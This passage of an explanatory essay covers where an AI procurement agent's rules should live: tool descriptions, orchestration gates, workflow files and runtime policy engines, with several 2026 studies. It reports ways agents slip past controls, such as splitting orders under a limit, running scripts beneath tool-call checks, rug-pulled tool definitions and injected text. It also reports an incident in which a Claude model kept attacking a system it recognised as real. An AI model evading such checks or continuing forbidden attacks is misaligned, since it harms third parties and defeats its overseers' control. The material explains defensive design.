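The model chooses a tool from its name, description and argument list, and can't see the program behind them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often descriptions don't match the code, using 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers written in Python. Software gathered each tool's description and the relevant code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two. It was asked separately whether they agreed and whether they disagreed, because a question's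 wording can bias the answer. If the two answers contradicted each other, a further prompt settled the case.

Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. Among the rest, the method found 1,907 whose description didn't match the code, or 9.93% of the full collection. One, for example, was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers. The most common fault, in about 35% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. In another 25% of cases, the description omitted side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere.

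People checked 200 tools that the method had passed and 200 that it had flagged. They found 5 missed faults among the passed tools and 8 false alarms among the flagged ones. The method passed about 15,100 tools in total, so the same miss rate would mean nearly 380 missed faults. The true share of faulty tools may therefore be closer to 11.5%, though an estimate based on five cases is rough. About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the faults, so a carefully maintained company server may do much better than the average public one.

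*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,449 of 10,831 servers, almost a third, gave a wrong meaning for at least one parameter. In the purchase order schema, for example, the description might call the amount a total with tax while the code treats it as the net price. A call within the limit of 5,000 could then produce an order above it.

Descriptions also influence which tool the agent uses. When several servers offered the same function, models chose the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with 20% if they had chosen at random. If the company adds the new order tool with its limit but leaves an older, unlimited one connected, the agent's choice may depend on which has the better description. Improving the new tool's description would help, but removing the old tool would ensure that the agent can't use it.

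### Whose requirement is it?

In practice, whoever maintains a tool controls the requirements in its schema. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone can publish a server for the protocol. A company that connects its agent to a software supplier's purchasing server also takes on the supplier's limits. If the supplier happens to set the same EUR 5,000 maximum as the company, the agent will appear to follow the company's rule. The supplier may then raise its maximum to EUR 8,000 in the next update to suit other customers, and the new limit will apply to the company's agent even though nobody in procurement approved either of the supplier's limits.

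The company may not hear about the change. Servers that announce changes to their tools should notify subscribed clients, but the notification defined in the specification indicates only that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one. Gertler and colleagues describe a deliberate version of the problem, known as a rug pull, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. Well-meant updates can cause trouble too. Ge and colleagues note that a change to an interface can alter behaviour that people had already accepted.

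A company can keep a copy of the tool definitions it reviewed and block any tool whose definition has since changed. This catches an edited limit or description, but not a change to the supplier's code that leaves the schema the same.

It is safer for the company to put its own small server between the agent and the supplier. This server offers only the tools the company wants, with the company's limits, and only it holds the password for the supplier's system. Liu (2026) likewise argues in *Contractual Skills* that written instructions can state that a discount needs human approval, but the software that connects the agent to the tool must enforce it.

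Ownership can be unclear even inside one company. In Python, the protocol's standard software can generate a tool's description from the docstring, a note that explains a function to other programmers. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't realise this, which would explain many of the missing descriptions. A programmer who shortens a docstring while tidying up could delete "Do not split one purchase into several orders" from the agent's input. The head of procurement may regard that sentence as her rule, but she would have no reason to look at the change.

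## Requirements written in orchestration code

Orchestration code determines what happens between calls to the model. The model can't skip a step that the code controls, however it interprets its prompt.

For the procurement agent, the program could enforce the order of steps by withholding the drafting tool until the model has three quotes. It could also branch, sending software licences but not office chairs through a data protection check. Besides capping the number of turns, it could wait for a manager's approval and limit how often the model may retry a rejected order. The model still does the work inside each step, and although the program can easily count three quotes, it can't easily check whether they are for comparable chairs.

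### An approval gate

In simplified Python, the gate for the EUR 5,000 rule could look like this:

```python
def create_order(proposal):
    order = price_from_catalogue(proposal)
    if order.vendor not in approved_vendors():
        return "Refused: vendor not approved"

    total = order.price + ordered_in_last_30_days(order.request_id)
    if total > 5000:
        approval = find_unused_approval(order)
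        if approval is None:
            ask_cost_centre_manager(order)
            end_run("Waiting for approval")
        mark_as_used(approval)

    return purchasing_system.place(order)
```

The program runs this function whenever the model proposes an order. Suppose the model proposes ordering the forty chairs. The function looks up the price with tax and delivery, which is EUR 7,200, so a wrong total from the model has no effect. The vendor is on the list, and there are no earlier orders for the same request. Because the total is above EUR 5,000 and no approval exists, the function asks the manager for approval and ends the run, so the model can't try something else. The manager approves the next morning, and the program starts the run again. When the model proposes the same order, the function finds the approval, marks it as used and places the order.

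The approval has to match the vendor, the items and the price. Otherwise the model could get approval for chairs and order desks. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) includes a similar rule among its example specifications: a confirmation token must be the one issued for the earlier request, and the agent can't use it again. The function marks the approval as used before it places the order. If the program crashes between these two steps, the manager has to approve again, which is better than the company receiving the order twice.

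If the model splits the purchase into two orders of EUR 3,600, the first goes through. The second brings the total to EUR 7,200 and needs approval, but by then twenty chairs have already been ordered. Two copies of the agent running at once could both read a total of zero and both place an order, so the developer also has to lock the request while the function runs. If the employee files a second request, the sum starts again from zero. Adding up orders by cost centre would catch this, but would also hold up unrelated purchases.

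### The price of precision

The function specifies several details that the sentence in the prompt omits. Tax counts towards the limit, the period is thirty days, and an order for exactly EUR 5,000 needs no approval because the code uses `>` instead of `>=`. The head of procurement might disagree with any of these choices, but she would have to read the Python code to find them.

In a working system she would also have to find them among code that converts currencies, handles failed connections and writes logs. A programmer changing how the agent handles a slow vendor website may be editing a few lines away from the spending limit. Barke and Murali describe an agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories, workflows and execution traces, so someone who understood the gate would still know only part of what governs the agent.

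The code also depends on a framework, a library that supplies the loop and the means to pause and resume it. LangGraph represents a workflow as a graph of steps, CrewAI as roles and tasks, and AutoGen as a conversation between agents, so the code that pauses for the manager is different in each. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) describes moving between frameworks as tedious and error-prone, and mentions the deprecation of AutoGen, whose users have had to migrate to Microsoft's newer framework. A company that migrates may have to rewrite its approval gate even though the approval rule hasn't changed.

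Each fixed step also removes some of the flexibility for which the company chose an agent. Suppose a machine breaks down and only two approved vendors sell the part. A human buyer would note this and proceed with two quotes. If the code requires three quotes, the program will stop, or the model will get a meaningless third quote just to continue. The developer can add exceptions for rare parts and emergencies, but after enough exceptions the company might as well use an ordinary workflow program.

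A milder arrangement controls the order of the steps but leaves their execution to the model. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), a tool gives the model one instruction from a written procedure per call, and the model is supposed to finish that step before asking for the next. Starting the procedure still depends on the system prompt, which names the procedure, forbids improvisation and instructs the model to call the tool first. These instructions were sufficient for all four models in the study. The written procedures also needed debugging. In pilot runs, an automated checker and step-by-step records revealed wrong tool names, conflicts between schemas and code, and incorrect branches.

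### Moving the workflow into a file

Several projects move the steps and branches out of the program into a file that more people can read. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that frameworks such as LangGraph tie workflows too closely to Python, which makes agents hard to modify and to share with people who don't program. Its language uses YAML, a text format of indented names and values. The keywords include `task` for a new conversation with the model, `if` for a branch, `while` for a loop with a maximum number of rounds, and `input` for a question to the user. An interpreter runs the steps in order. The file also shows which earlier results each step receives.

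An AgentSPEX file could express the approval rule as an `if` on the total followed by a request for approval. The built-in `input` prompts the user, here the employee who wants the chairs, so the company would need a separate tool to reach the manager. If the next step lets the model fill in the order, the model could order something the manager hasn't seen. The file shows the sequence of steps, but the company still has to tie each approval to a particular order.

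Wang and colleagues compared enforced workflows with the same workflows written into a prompt. On 403 difficult questions about AI research papers, GPT-5 answered 43.7% correctly with enforced steps, 33.8% with the workflow in its prompt, and 37.2% with an ordinary prompt and no workflow. Describing the procedure without enforcing it therefore seems to have reduced accuracy. The same pattern appeared on 90 chemistry questions, although the enforced workflow beat the described one by only five questions. On three other benchmarks, the described workflow did slightly better than no workflow, and the enforced one did best. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not how often a model skips a step that it has only read about.

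In the project's user study, 23 people compared the same workflow written in AgentSPEX and in LangGraph, with the names hidden. Participants generally found AgentSPEX easier to read and start with, but most would choose LangGraph for a complex workflow with many steps. The result is mixed for a language meant to replace such code. Nearly all participants had programmed before, so the study can't show whether a head of procurement would understand the file.

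Salesforce's *Agent Script* explicitly separates the decisions the author has fixed from those the model may make. It is a vendor's account of its own product and contains no measurements. An action in the file can have an `available when` condition, such as a manager's approval of the order. The software checks the condition on every turn and, while it is false, leaves the action out of the list it sends to the model. The author can also tie each argument of an action to a stored value or write three dots to let the model fill it in. Because the conditions don't involve the model, a developer can test them without calling one.

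Salesforce presents a product-returns agent in three versions, from fully scripted to mostly free. In the fully scripted version, the instructions tell the model to confirm that the customer wants to return the order before it issues the return. The condition on that action checks that the order exists, that it is eligible and that no return has been issued yet, but not that the customer has confirmed. The model could therefore skip the confirmation, although Salesforce describes every decision in this version as authored. When a file mixes instructions with enforced conditions, a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

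A condition is also only as reliable as the value it checks. The procurement agent's gate works if the `approved` value comes from the approval system, but if the model fills it in from the conversation, an employee can open the gate by claiming that the boss has agreed. Salesforce's customer verification example correctly takes the value from the result of the verification action.

Salesforce published the language and its development tools in April 2026, but the agents run only on Salesforce's infrastructure. Amini and colleagues developed Oracle's Agent Spec language to avoid this dependence. It describes a workflow as a graph in which one kind of connection specifies which steps may follow a given step and another specifies where each result goes. Adapters run the same description on LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Oracle's own WayFlow. The description covers the workflow's structure but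 not the code inside the tools, so a spending limit in a tool's code would not move with it.

Running the same description in different frameworks doesn't guarantee the same performance either. In Oracle's tests, AutoGen did better on complex reasoning tasks but took longer, while CrewAI was slow and gained little accuracy. A graph can also show that an approval comes before an order without showing who requires the approval. Agent Spec has a metadata field where a company could record the owner and the reason, but it is optional and empty by default.

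### Dividing authority between people and agents

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a language for software development shared by people and agents, with a focus on authority. A protocol file divides the work into modes, each with its own tools. In the standard team, agents in the producer mode can edit and test code but can't merge it into the product, while agents in the reviewer mode can merge code but can't edit it. A person is in charge of each mode, and only a person can move the work from one to the other. A procurement department could similarly let one mode draft orders and another send them.

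Within a mode, validators check the work and return "pass", "warn" or "blocker". After a warning, the agent may attempt a limited number of repairs. If the repairs fail, or if a validator returns a blocker, the work stops until a person decides, and no agent can override this. The software issues a single-use token after a successful check and doesn't start a task without one. Prifti and colleagues prove that agents can't skip validation if they can't forge tokens, have no tools outside their mode, and can act only through this software.

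The proof guarantees that a check happens, but not that its verdict is right. A validator can be a language model applying criteria written in prose, which brings back some of the uncertainty of prompts. One faulty validator that always returns a blocker would also stop all work. Prifti and colleagues accept this because a person will notice the stoppage and can see which validator caused it, whereas an unnoticed bad change may cause damage for months. The same reasoning favours chairs that arrive late over chairs that nobody authorised, at least while false alarms are rare.

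The main experiment used real software bugs to test one instruction, which was to make the smallest change that fixes the reported fault and leave unrelated files alone. On 191 tasks, an agent fixed 49.7% of the bugs without this instruction and 49.2% with it in the prompt. When software checked each change against the instruction and returned faulty ones for up to four attempts, the rate rose to 59.7%. The full protocol software reached 60.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result of this simple loop.

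Across four runs, which included these tasks in a separate round of scoring, the protocol's bug-fix rate was 13.6 to 20.4 percentage points higher than the prompt's. Prifti and colleagues give a range of 14 to 22 points, which appears to draw partly on the comparison with no instruction. In one of the four runs, the protocol's advantage over no instruction was not statistically significant. With a much weaker model, the protocol did no better than the prompt because the model often couldn't repair the faults the validator found.

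The gain is real, but it doesn't show that unskippable gates help. The agent in the loop received feedback and several more attempts, which would probably help even if the software enforced nothing. The protocol software also ran in an advisory setting that never stopped the work. Prifti and colleagues explain that a benchmark counts a stopped task as a failure, so a gate gets no credit for rightly waiting for a person.

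They did not count how often agents broke a rule with and without the protocol. They report no violations in 17 automated tests of the protocol software, each with up to 10,000 random inputs. These tests suggest that the software does what its designers intended, but none involved an agent trying to finish a job.

The reference implementation, snodo, is still in beta. Its documentation warns that a protocol file is "executable input, like a Makefile" (a file of commands for building software). Anyone who can edit a protocol file can therefore change what the system executes. A readable file may let more people review a rule, but changes to it need the same care as changes to code.

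### A settlement with a ledger

If the rules are in software outside the model, a company should be able to replace the model without losing them. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. A ledger checks every attempted act against the actual state of the simulated world. It permanently records valid acts and refuses the others with a machine-readable reason. The inhabitants can't alter the ledger, just as the procurement agent can't alter the purchasing system's records.

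Before the experiments on the inhabitants, the team fixed five properties to check:

- There is only one accepted history.
- The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a reason.
- An inhabitant's duties can be recovered from the record alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The inhabitants normally run on conventional programs that store beliefs and choose actions. Marsden and colleagues replaced these with a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, whose only memory was what the settlement's software supplied. They ran it three times in each of four situations. In the quiet runs, the number of accepted acts rose from 16–18 to 321–429. None of the five properties changed.

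All 2,581 of the language model's claims to have completed a duty were true. This is a good result for the model, but it means that the ledger never had to reject a false claim. Marsden and colleagues therefore describe this property as held, not as tested under load. Similarly, an approval gate for purchases above EUR 5,000 would have a perfect record in an office that never made such a purchase.

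In harder tests of the ledger, the team stopped the inhabitants' programs in the middle of a task and restarted them, in some runs with no memory in the language model. The inhabitants recovered their duties from the record, and the ledger accepted no work twice. A procurement agent needs this protection if it crashes just after placing an order and can't remember placing it.

The team also told the inhabitants about a batch of ore that had never existed. Those set to trust the source made roughly 900 attempts to act on this belief in each run, while those set to distrust it made none. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. A procurement agent that wrongly believes its order has been approved could do the same. The gate would protect the budget, but the company would still pay for every useless call to the model, so a retry limit is worth adding.

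These futile attempts came from the team's own conventional programs, which could not learn from a refusal. When another inhabitant had reserved something they needed, these programs tried about 41 times per run, whereas the language model tried one to three times. In a further test, the team removed the filter that decides which observations the conventional programs store as beliefs. Accepted acts fell from about 17 to 6 per run. The five properties again held, although no inhabitant attempted an invalid act in those runs.

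One objection is that the team built the ledger to enforce these properties, so its success is unsurprising. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and that testing whether they do under load is still worthwhile. This answer is fair for the refusals and restarts, where thousands of invalid attempts and several crashes could have exposed a fault. It is weaker for the false claims of completion, because none occurred.

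The study also shows how much depends on getting the rules outside the agents right. In separate experiments, the team kept the inhabitants' programs the same and changed how a tribunal in the settlement assigned blame when saboteurs caused a mine to collapse. One rule kept the reading that each warning had replaced, so that a sudden alarm led to a closer examination. Without this rule, the tribunal blamed an innocent inhabitant in 44 of 107 verdicts, and with it the number fell to 4.

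When the team made the rule unreliable, false accusations rose about tenfold, but the number of verdicts stayed the same and one routine indicator improved. The approval gate could also fail without obvious signs if `price_from_catalogue` used last year's prices.

The tribunal's verdicts also depended on the evidence available. With no physical evidence, it blamed innocent inhabitants in 60 of 102 cases when it could consult the inhabitants' beliefs, and left all 102 unexplained when it couldn't. After the team added truthful eyewitnesses, access to beliefs led to 16 more correct identifications in 107 cases, and no verdict that relied on a witness identified the wrong inhabitant. Marsden and colleagues had predicted that, as evidence deteriorated, the settlement would become less decisive before it became less accurate. They report that the results refuted this twice.

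This evidence comes from one simulated world and one language model running at one speed, and the experiments on the inhabitants' programs had three runs per condition. The team never changed the programs and the ledger's rules at the same time. More importantly for a company that relies on an approval gate, no capable agent had a reason to look for a way around the ledger. A procurement agent with another route to a vendor's shop, such as a logged-in browser, could order chairs without calling `create_order`.

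## Requirements written in configuration and runtime policies

Configuration determines whether the procurement agent has a logged-in browser. Before the agent runs, an administrator decides which tools it may use, which credentials it holds and which network addresses it can reach. These settings stay the same whatever the agent does during a run. Software evaluates a runtime policy for every proposed action, so the result can depend on the price, the vendor or what the agent did earlier. Withholding a permission is enough to stop the agent from adding vendors. The EUR 5,000 limit needs a runtime policy, because the agent may place some orders but not others.

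### Permissions, credentials and network access

A company can give the agent its own account in the purchasing system, with the right to create orders but not to edit vendor records. The purchasing system will reject such an edit whether it comes from a tool, a browser or a script, provided the agent has no other account. The company can also restrict the network so that the agent can reach only the purchasing system and the catalogues of approved vendors, and cannot connect to any other shop to place an order. Neither setting depends on how the model interprets its instructions, and an administrator can test both in a few minutes.

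A permission covers a kind of action regardless of the circumstances. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for Slack, a workplace chat service, which is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Similarly, a procurement agent allowed to read quotes and email vendors could send one vendor's confidential price to a competitor, and each step would be within its permissions.

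Permissions also tend to outlast their purpose. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* summarises Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which warns of agents accumulating access that is "rarely revoked" and for which no person is accountable. If an engineer lets the procurement agent add vendors during a data migration in March, it may well still have that permission in October.

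Microsoft has announced a partial remedy called Dynamic Permissions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026), an agent receives only the authority required for an approved task, which can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. The agent can't obtain authority that its user lacks. Someone still has to decide what a task such as "order office chairs" entitles an agent to do.

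### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is a program that evaluates rules a company stores outside its applications. Two well-known languages for such rules are Rego, from the Open Policy Agent (OPA) project, and Cedar, from Amazon. An engine would handle the forty chairs at EUR 7,200 roughly as follows.

1. The host, meaning the software that runs the agent, intercepts the proposed order before it executes.
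2. The host collects the context, such as the catalogue price, the current list of approved vendors and the employee's cost centre.
3. The engine evaluates the rules against this context.
4. The engine returns a decision, and the host carries it out by placing the order, blocking it or escalating it to a manager.
5. The host logs the proposed call, the context and the decision.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends that the log also record which version of the policy was in force. An auditor can then repeat the evaluation and check that it gives the same answer. This works only if the engine always produces the same decision from the same inputs, which isn't guaranteed when a second language model judges the call.

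In Rego, the vendor rule and a simple version of the spending limit could look like this:

```rego
package procurement

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    approved_vendor
    order.amount_eur <= 5000
}

verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
    approved_vendor
    order.amount_eur > 5000
}

order := input.policy_target.value if {
    input.tool.name == "create_purchase_order"
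}

approved_vendor if {
    order.vendor_id in input.snapshot.approved_vendors
}
```

The policy denies everything that no rule allows. An order of up to EUR 5,000 from an approved vendor goes through, and a larger one goes to a manager. If the host supplies no vendor list, neither condition holds and the engine denies the order. The default also blocks catalogue searches and every other tool, so a complete policy needs rules that allow them.

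This file contains nothing about retries or lost connections, so it is easier to review than an approval gate in the middle of a program. But the head of procurement probably can't read Rego any better than Python. An engineer could move the number 5,000 into a separate data file for her to edit. Kaptein and colleagues suggest something similar, a library of ready-made rules in which a compliance officer only fills in the values. The head of procurement would still need an engineer to tell her whether `amount_eur` includes tax.

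A company also has to decide whether to stop all its agents when the engine fails or let them continue without checks. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable choice where a regulator requires the controls. Stopping them would also delay the procurement agent's order for EUR 900 worth of printer paper.

### What Microsoft's specification fixes

OPA and Cedar answer questions about structured data, but they have no concept of an agent's loop. As Microsoft points out, someone has to decide when to consult them, what information to supply and how to carry out the answer. The Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft (2026) announced in June, standardises these decisions. Its central artefact is a manifest, which for the procurement agent could look like this:

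```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata:
  name: procurement-agent
tools:
  create_purchase_order:
    type: Tool
    id: create_purchase_order
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy:
      id: purchase_policy
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
policies:
  purchase_policy:
    type: rego
    query: data.procurement.verdict
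    bundle: ./policy
```

With this manifest, the Rego policy evaluates the arguments of every tool call before the call runs. ACS can apply a policy at eight points: at the start and end of a session, on the user's input, on the final output, and before and after each model call and tool call. A manifest can also name the system that handles approvals, and classifiers or language models that add evidence before the engine decides.

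The EUR 5,000 limit is in the Rego policy, and the host supplies the list of vendors. The manifest specifies when a check runs and what it examines, but not the rule that the policy engine applies. Anyone who wants to know the company's spending limit therefore has to read the Rego policy.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) defines five verdicts: "allow", "deny", "escalate", "warn" and "transform". "Warn" lets the host proceed while it records or shows a warning, and "transform" replaces the content, for example with a redacted version. An escalated call may not go ahead if no approval system is available. An error inside ACS also counts as a denial.

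The same manifest and policy work in several programming languages, so a company that changes its agent framework could keep its purchasing rule, whereas it might have to rewrite an approval gate in orchestration code. The new framework would still need an adapter to intercept the calls. ACS only returns verdicts, so it offers no protection if the host doesn't request a verdict or doesn't enforce it.

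Microsoft still labels ACS a public preview and warns that details may change. Its announcement explains the design but contains no measurements of how well the checks work in practice. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the default log includes the decision and the policy's identifier but omits the tool's arguments. This keeps confidential data out of the log, but an auditor could see only that the agent's order went to a manager, not that it was for EUR 7,200, so the company would have to record the amount elsewhere.

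### Two orders of EUR 3,000

Suppose an employee needs chairs for EUR 6,000, and the agent places two orders of EUR 3,000. The Rego policy above compares each order with EUR 5,000 and allows both. Every component has worked correctly, but the company has spent EUR 6,000 without the approval its rule requires.

Kaptein and colleagues, whose paper has the subtitle "Policies on Paths", argue that many requirements concern a sequence of actions and can't be checked one action at a time. They define a policy as a function of the execution so far:

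```text
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

Here `A` is the agent, including registered details such as its owner and purpose. `P_i` is the path, a list of all completed steps `s_1` to `s_i`, each with its type, input and output. The proposed next step, `s*`, has a type and an input but no output yet. `Σ` is information the engine maintains across all the company's agents. The result is the probability that carrying out `s*` would violate policy `j`, which is 0 or 1 for most practical rules.

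Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 otherwise, regardless of the path, the amount or the shared information. A limit on each order depends on the amount but not on the path. A prompt changes which steps the model is likely to propose but doesn't evaluate them, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

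For the purchasing rule, the function could add the proposed order to earlier orders for the same purchase. It would return 1 if the total exceeds EUR 5,000 and there is no approval, and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed order | Limit on each order | Limit on the path |
|---|---|---|
| First, EUR 3,000 | 3,000: allow | 0 + 3,000 = 3,000: allow |
| Second, EUR 3,000 | 3,000: allow | 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000: ask the manager |

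As with the approval gate in orchestration code, half of the chairs are already on order by the time the rule takes effect. The path also covers only one run of one agent, so if the employee starts a new run after lunch, or a colleague's agent places the other order, the earlier purchase has to be in `Σ`. The information in `Σ` may be slightly out of date. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine they describe, made by Kyvvu, may miss violations when many agents act at once. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu.

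ACS stores nothing between calls, so the host has to send the earlier orders with each one. An engineer could add `sum(input.snapshot.earlier_amounts)` to the Rego policy and compare the total with EUR 5,000. If the host omits this field, the engine can't calculate a total and denies the order. If the host checks only the current session and sends an empty list, the engine allows both orders.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

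```text
v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) ... (1 − π_n)
```

The company sets thresholds on this score. The engine allows an action that scores below the lowest threshold, blocks one that scores above the highest, and may pause the agent or ask a person when the score falls in between. A single policy that returns 1 makes the score 1, so the formula works well for yes-or-no rules. It is less reliable for graduated rules, because ten policies that each return 0.05 give a score of about 0.40, which might stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone. The score is also a probability only if the violations are independent, which related purchasing rules rarely are. Kyvvu's engine currently treats the values as a measure of severity because the data to calibrate them as probabilities doesn't exist yet. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

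It also assumes that agents don't plan around the checks. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of the time, but fragile. The spoofed tool calls in OpenAI's July incident suggest that it may already be false for the most capable models.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested rules about past events on working agents. Their monitor, FORGE, records the history as a graph, in which an arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language. A rule could stop the procurement agent from emailing a vendor only when the email may depend on a competitor's confidential quote.

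One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether text from outside sources can mislead an agent. Adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. This probably happened partly because FORGE cautiously treats each message from the model as dependent on everything the model has received in the conversation.

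The results were better in a simulated airline and a simulated shop, where all the agents had the business rules in their prompts. Adding FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason, so the agent can correct the mistake and continue. The median check in these tests took less than a millisecond.

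### When the facts are missing

An agent may be unable to apply a rule even when the rule is clear and correct. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The HR department has temporarily stored a pay guidance document there that only HR staff and managers may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool's response reveals this restriction, so the agent shares the document along with the rest.

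The PhantomPolicy benchmark contains 60 risky requests of this kind and 60 similar but harmless ones, all set in a simulated company's email and file system. Five models handled every request, and people reviewed the recordings. Without the company's rules, the models committed a violation in 95.3% of risky cases. Adding general rules to the prompt, without information about which files and people they applied to, reduced the rate to 40.7%. With these rules, the rate was 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 30% and 32% for three other models, and 85% for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that accounts for most of the spread.

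The improvement is surprisingly large, since the agents still lacked the facts they needed and could only pick up hints from the request or become more cautious in general. The reported errors on harmless requests include only violations, not refusals, so they don't show how much legitimate work this caution prevented. The prompt also instructed the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably made violations more common in the first place.

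Wu and Gong then tested an enforcement layer called Sentinel, which could use the organisation's records to look up a contact's role, the permitted readers of a document and what the agent had read earlier in the session. Before an outgoing action, Sentinel applied the action to a temporary copy of the records and checked the result against seven rules. Wu and Gong compared it with a simple filter that searched visible content for sums of money and words such as "salary". They ran both on the recordings made without rules in the prompt.

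| | Content filter | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 68.8% | 93.0% |
| Violations missed (of 304) | 182 | 37 |
| False alarms | 5 | 5 |

Sentinel missed 37 violations, 24 of them in risky cases. If it had blocked the others as they happened, about 8% of risky cases would still have ended in a violation, compared with 40.7% for rules in the prompt. The comparison is rough because Sentinel judged completed runs, and a blocked agent might have tried something else.

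The result is also close to a best case, because Wu and Gong wrote both the requests and Sentinel's rules, and the records were complete. When they removed records at random, performance fell almost in proportion. By one measure, Sentinel found every violation with complete records, 87% with nine-tenths of them and 52% with half. They express this as an upper limit, which better rules can't raise: the share of violations a system can detect is no higher than the share for which it has all the necessary facts.

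The same applies to the vendor rule. If procurement has suspended a vendor but the suspension is recorded only in an email, neither the agent nor the engine can act on it. The split purchase is harder still, because there may be no record that two requests are for chairs in the same meeting room. The company could define a purchase as everything that one cost centre orders from one vendor within thirty days. That would be cruder than the usual meaning, but an engine could look it up.

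### Faulty rules and unapproved numbers

A policy engine applies a faulty rule as reliably as a correct one. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own guarantee, since enforcement can't recover a condition that the policy omits. Suppose the company's rule applies to the total including tax, but the engineer or language model that translates it into Rego uses the net price. Orders that exceed the limit only because of tax will then go through every time, and the log will show that the agent complied because those orders satisfy the Rego version of the rule.

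Most rules omit details that the translator must fill in. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed instruction files from popular software projects. The large majority of the rules concerned things that software could observe, but most of these depended on details outside the text, such as which command runs the tests. Roughly one rule in six also required keeping track of several events, and these rules were the least likely to be self-contained. The files were for coding agents, but the purchasing rule has both difficulties.

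Whoever fills such a gap sets part of the company's policy. An engineer who uses thirty days to define a purchase, instead of seven or ninety, may be making a choice that nobody in procurement approved. A longer period or a lower limit sends more requests to managers, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers with too much to read and too little time may approve everything.

The available tools do little to show who chose a number. An ACS manifest has an optional free-form field where a company could name an owner. Kyvvu's engine can refuse to start an agent that has no registered owner, but that owner is the person responsible for the agent and may not know about the thirty days.

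Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs its decisions before letting it block anything. The head of procurement could then check which of last month's orders the policy would have stopped. She would quickly notice if printer paper was among them, but she is less likely to notice an order that the policy should have stopped and didn't, unless someone has deliberately included a few forbidden orders in the test.

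### Actions below the tool call

An engine that checks tool calls does not check everything a tool does once it runs. If the procurement agent can run scripts, it can write one that places an order on a vendor's website. The engine then receives only a request to run a file, perhaps one called `compare_prices.py`, instead of a purchase order.

Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to close this gap for coding agents. It enforces rules in the operating system, which handles every program start, file access and network connection, including those caused by a script. In their tests, tool-call checks caught almost none of the violations hidden inside another file, while ActPlane caught most violations overall. Its results still depended on how well requirements were translated into rules, because overly narrow rules missed violations and overly broad ones caused nearly all of its false alarms.

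The operating system, however, is a poor place to enforce a spending limit. It can block a connection to a vendor's website, but it can't readily distinguish an order for EUR 900 from one for EUR 7,200, because the price is inside an encrypted message. For the procurement agent, it makes more sense to use static settings to block other ways of placing orders. The agent gets no general browser and can't run scripts, and only the purchasing server holds the password for placing orders, so every order has to pass the runtime policy.

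### A setting that contradicted the prompt

Static settings can also be wrong, and the error may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into simulated computer networks. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. In six of them, the earliest from April, a model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations.

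The network worked as someone had configured it. The two companies had no shared statement of whether the test machines should have internet access, so neither could check the settings against one. The prompt said there was no internet access, but only the models relied on it. This made them more dangerous, because they assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That conclusion is convenient for the company that made the models. It also doesn't fully explain the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued the attack. A correct network setting would still have kept the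 model from reaching the target.

A company could make the same mistake when it tests its procurement agent. It might tell the agent in the prompt that all orders are simulated, but put the password for the live purchasing system in the configuration. An agent that believes the prompt has no reason to hesitate before ordering a thousand chairs. Before the test, someone should use the agent's credentials to order a box of pens and check whether the order appears in the live system.

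## The argument for a separate requirements document

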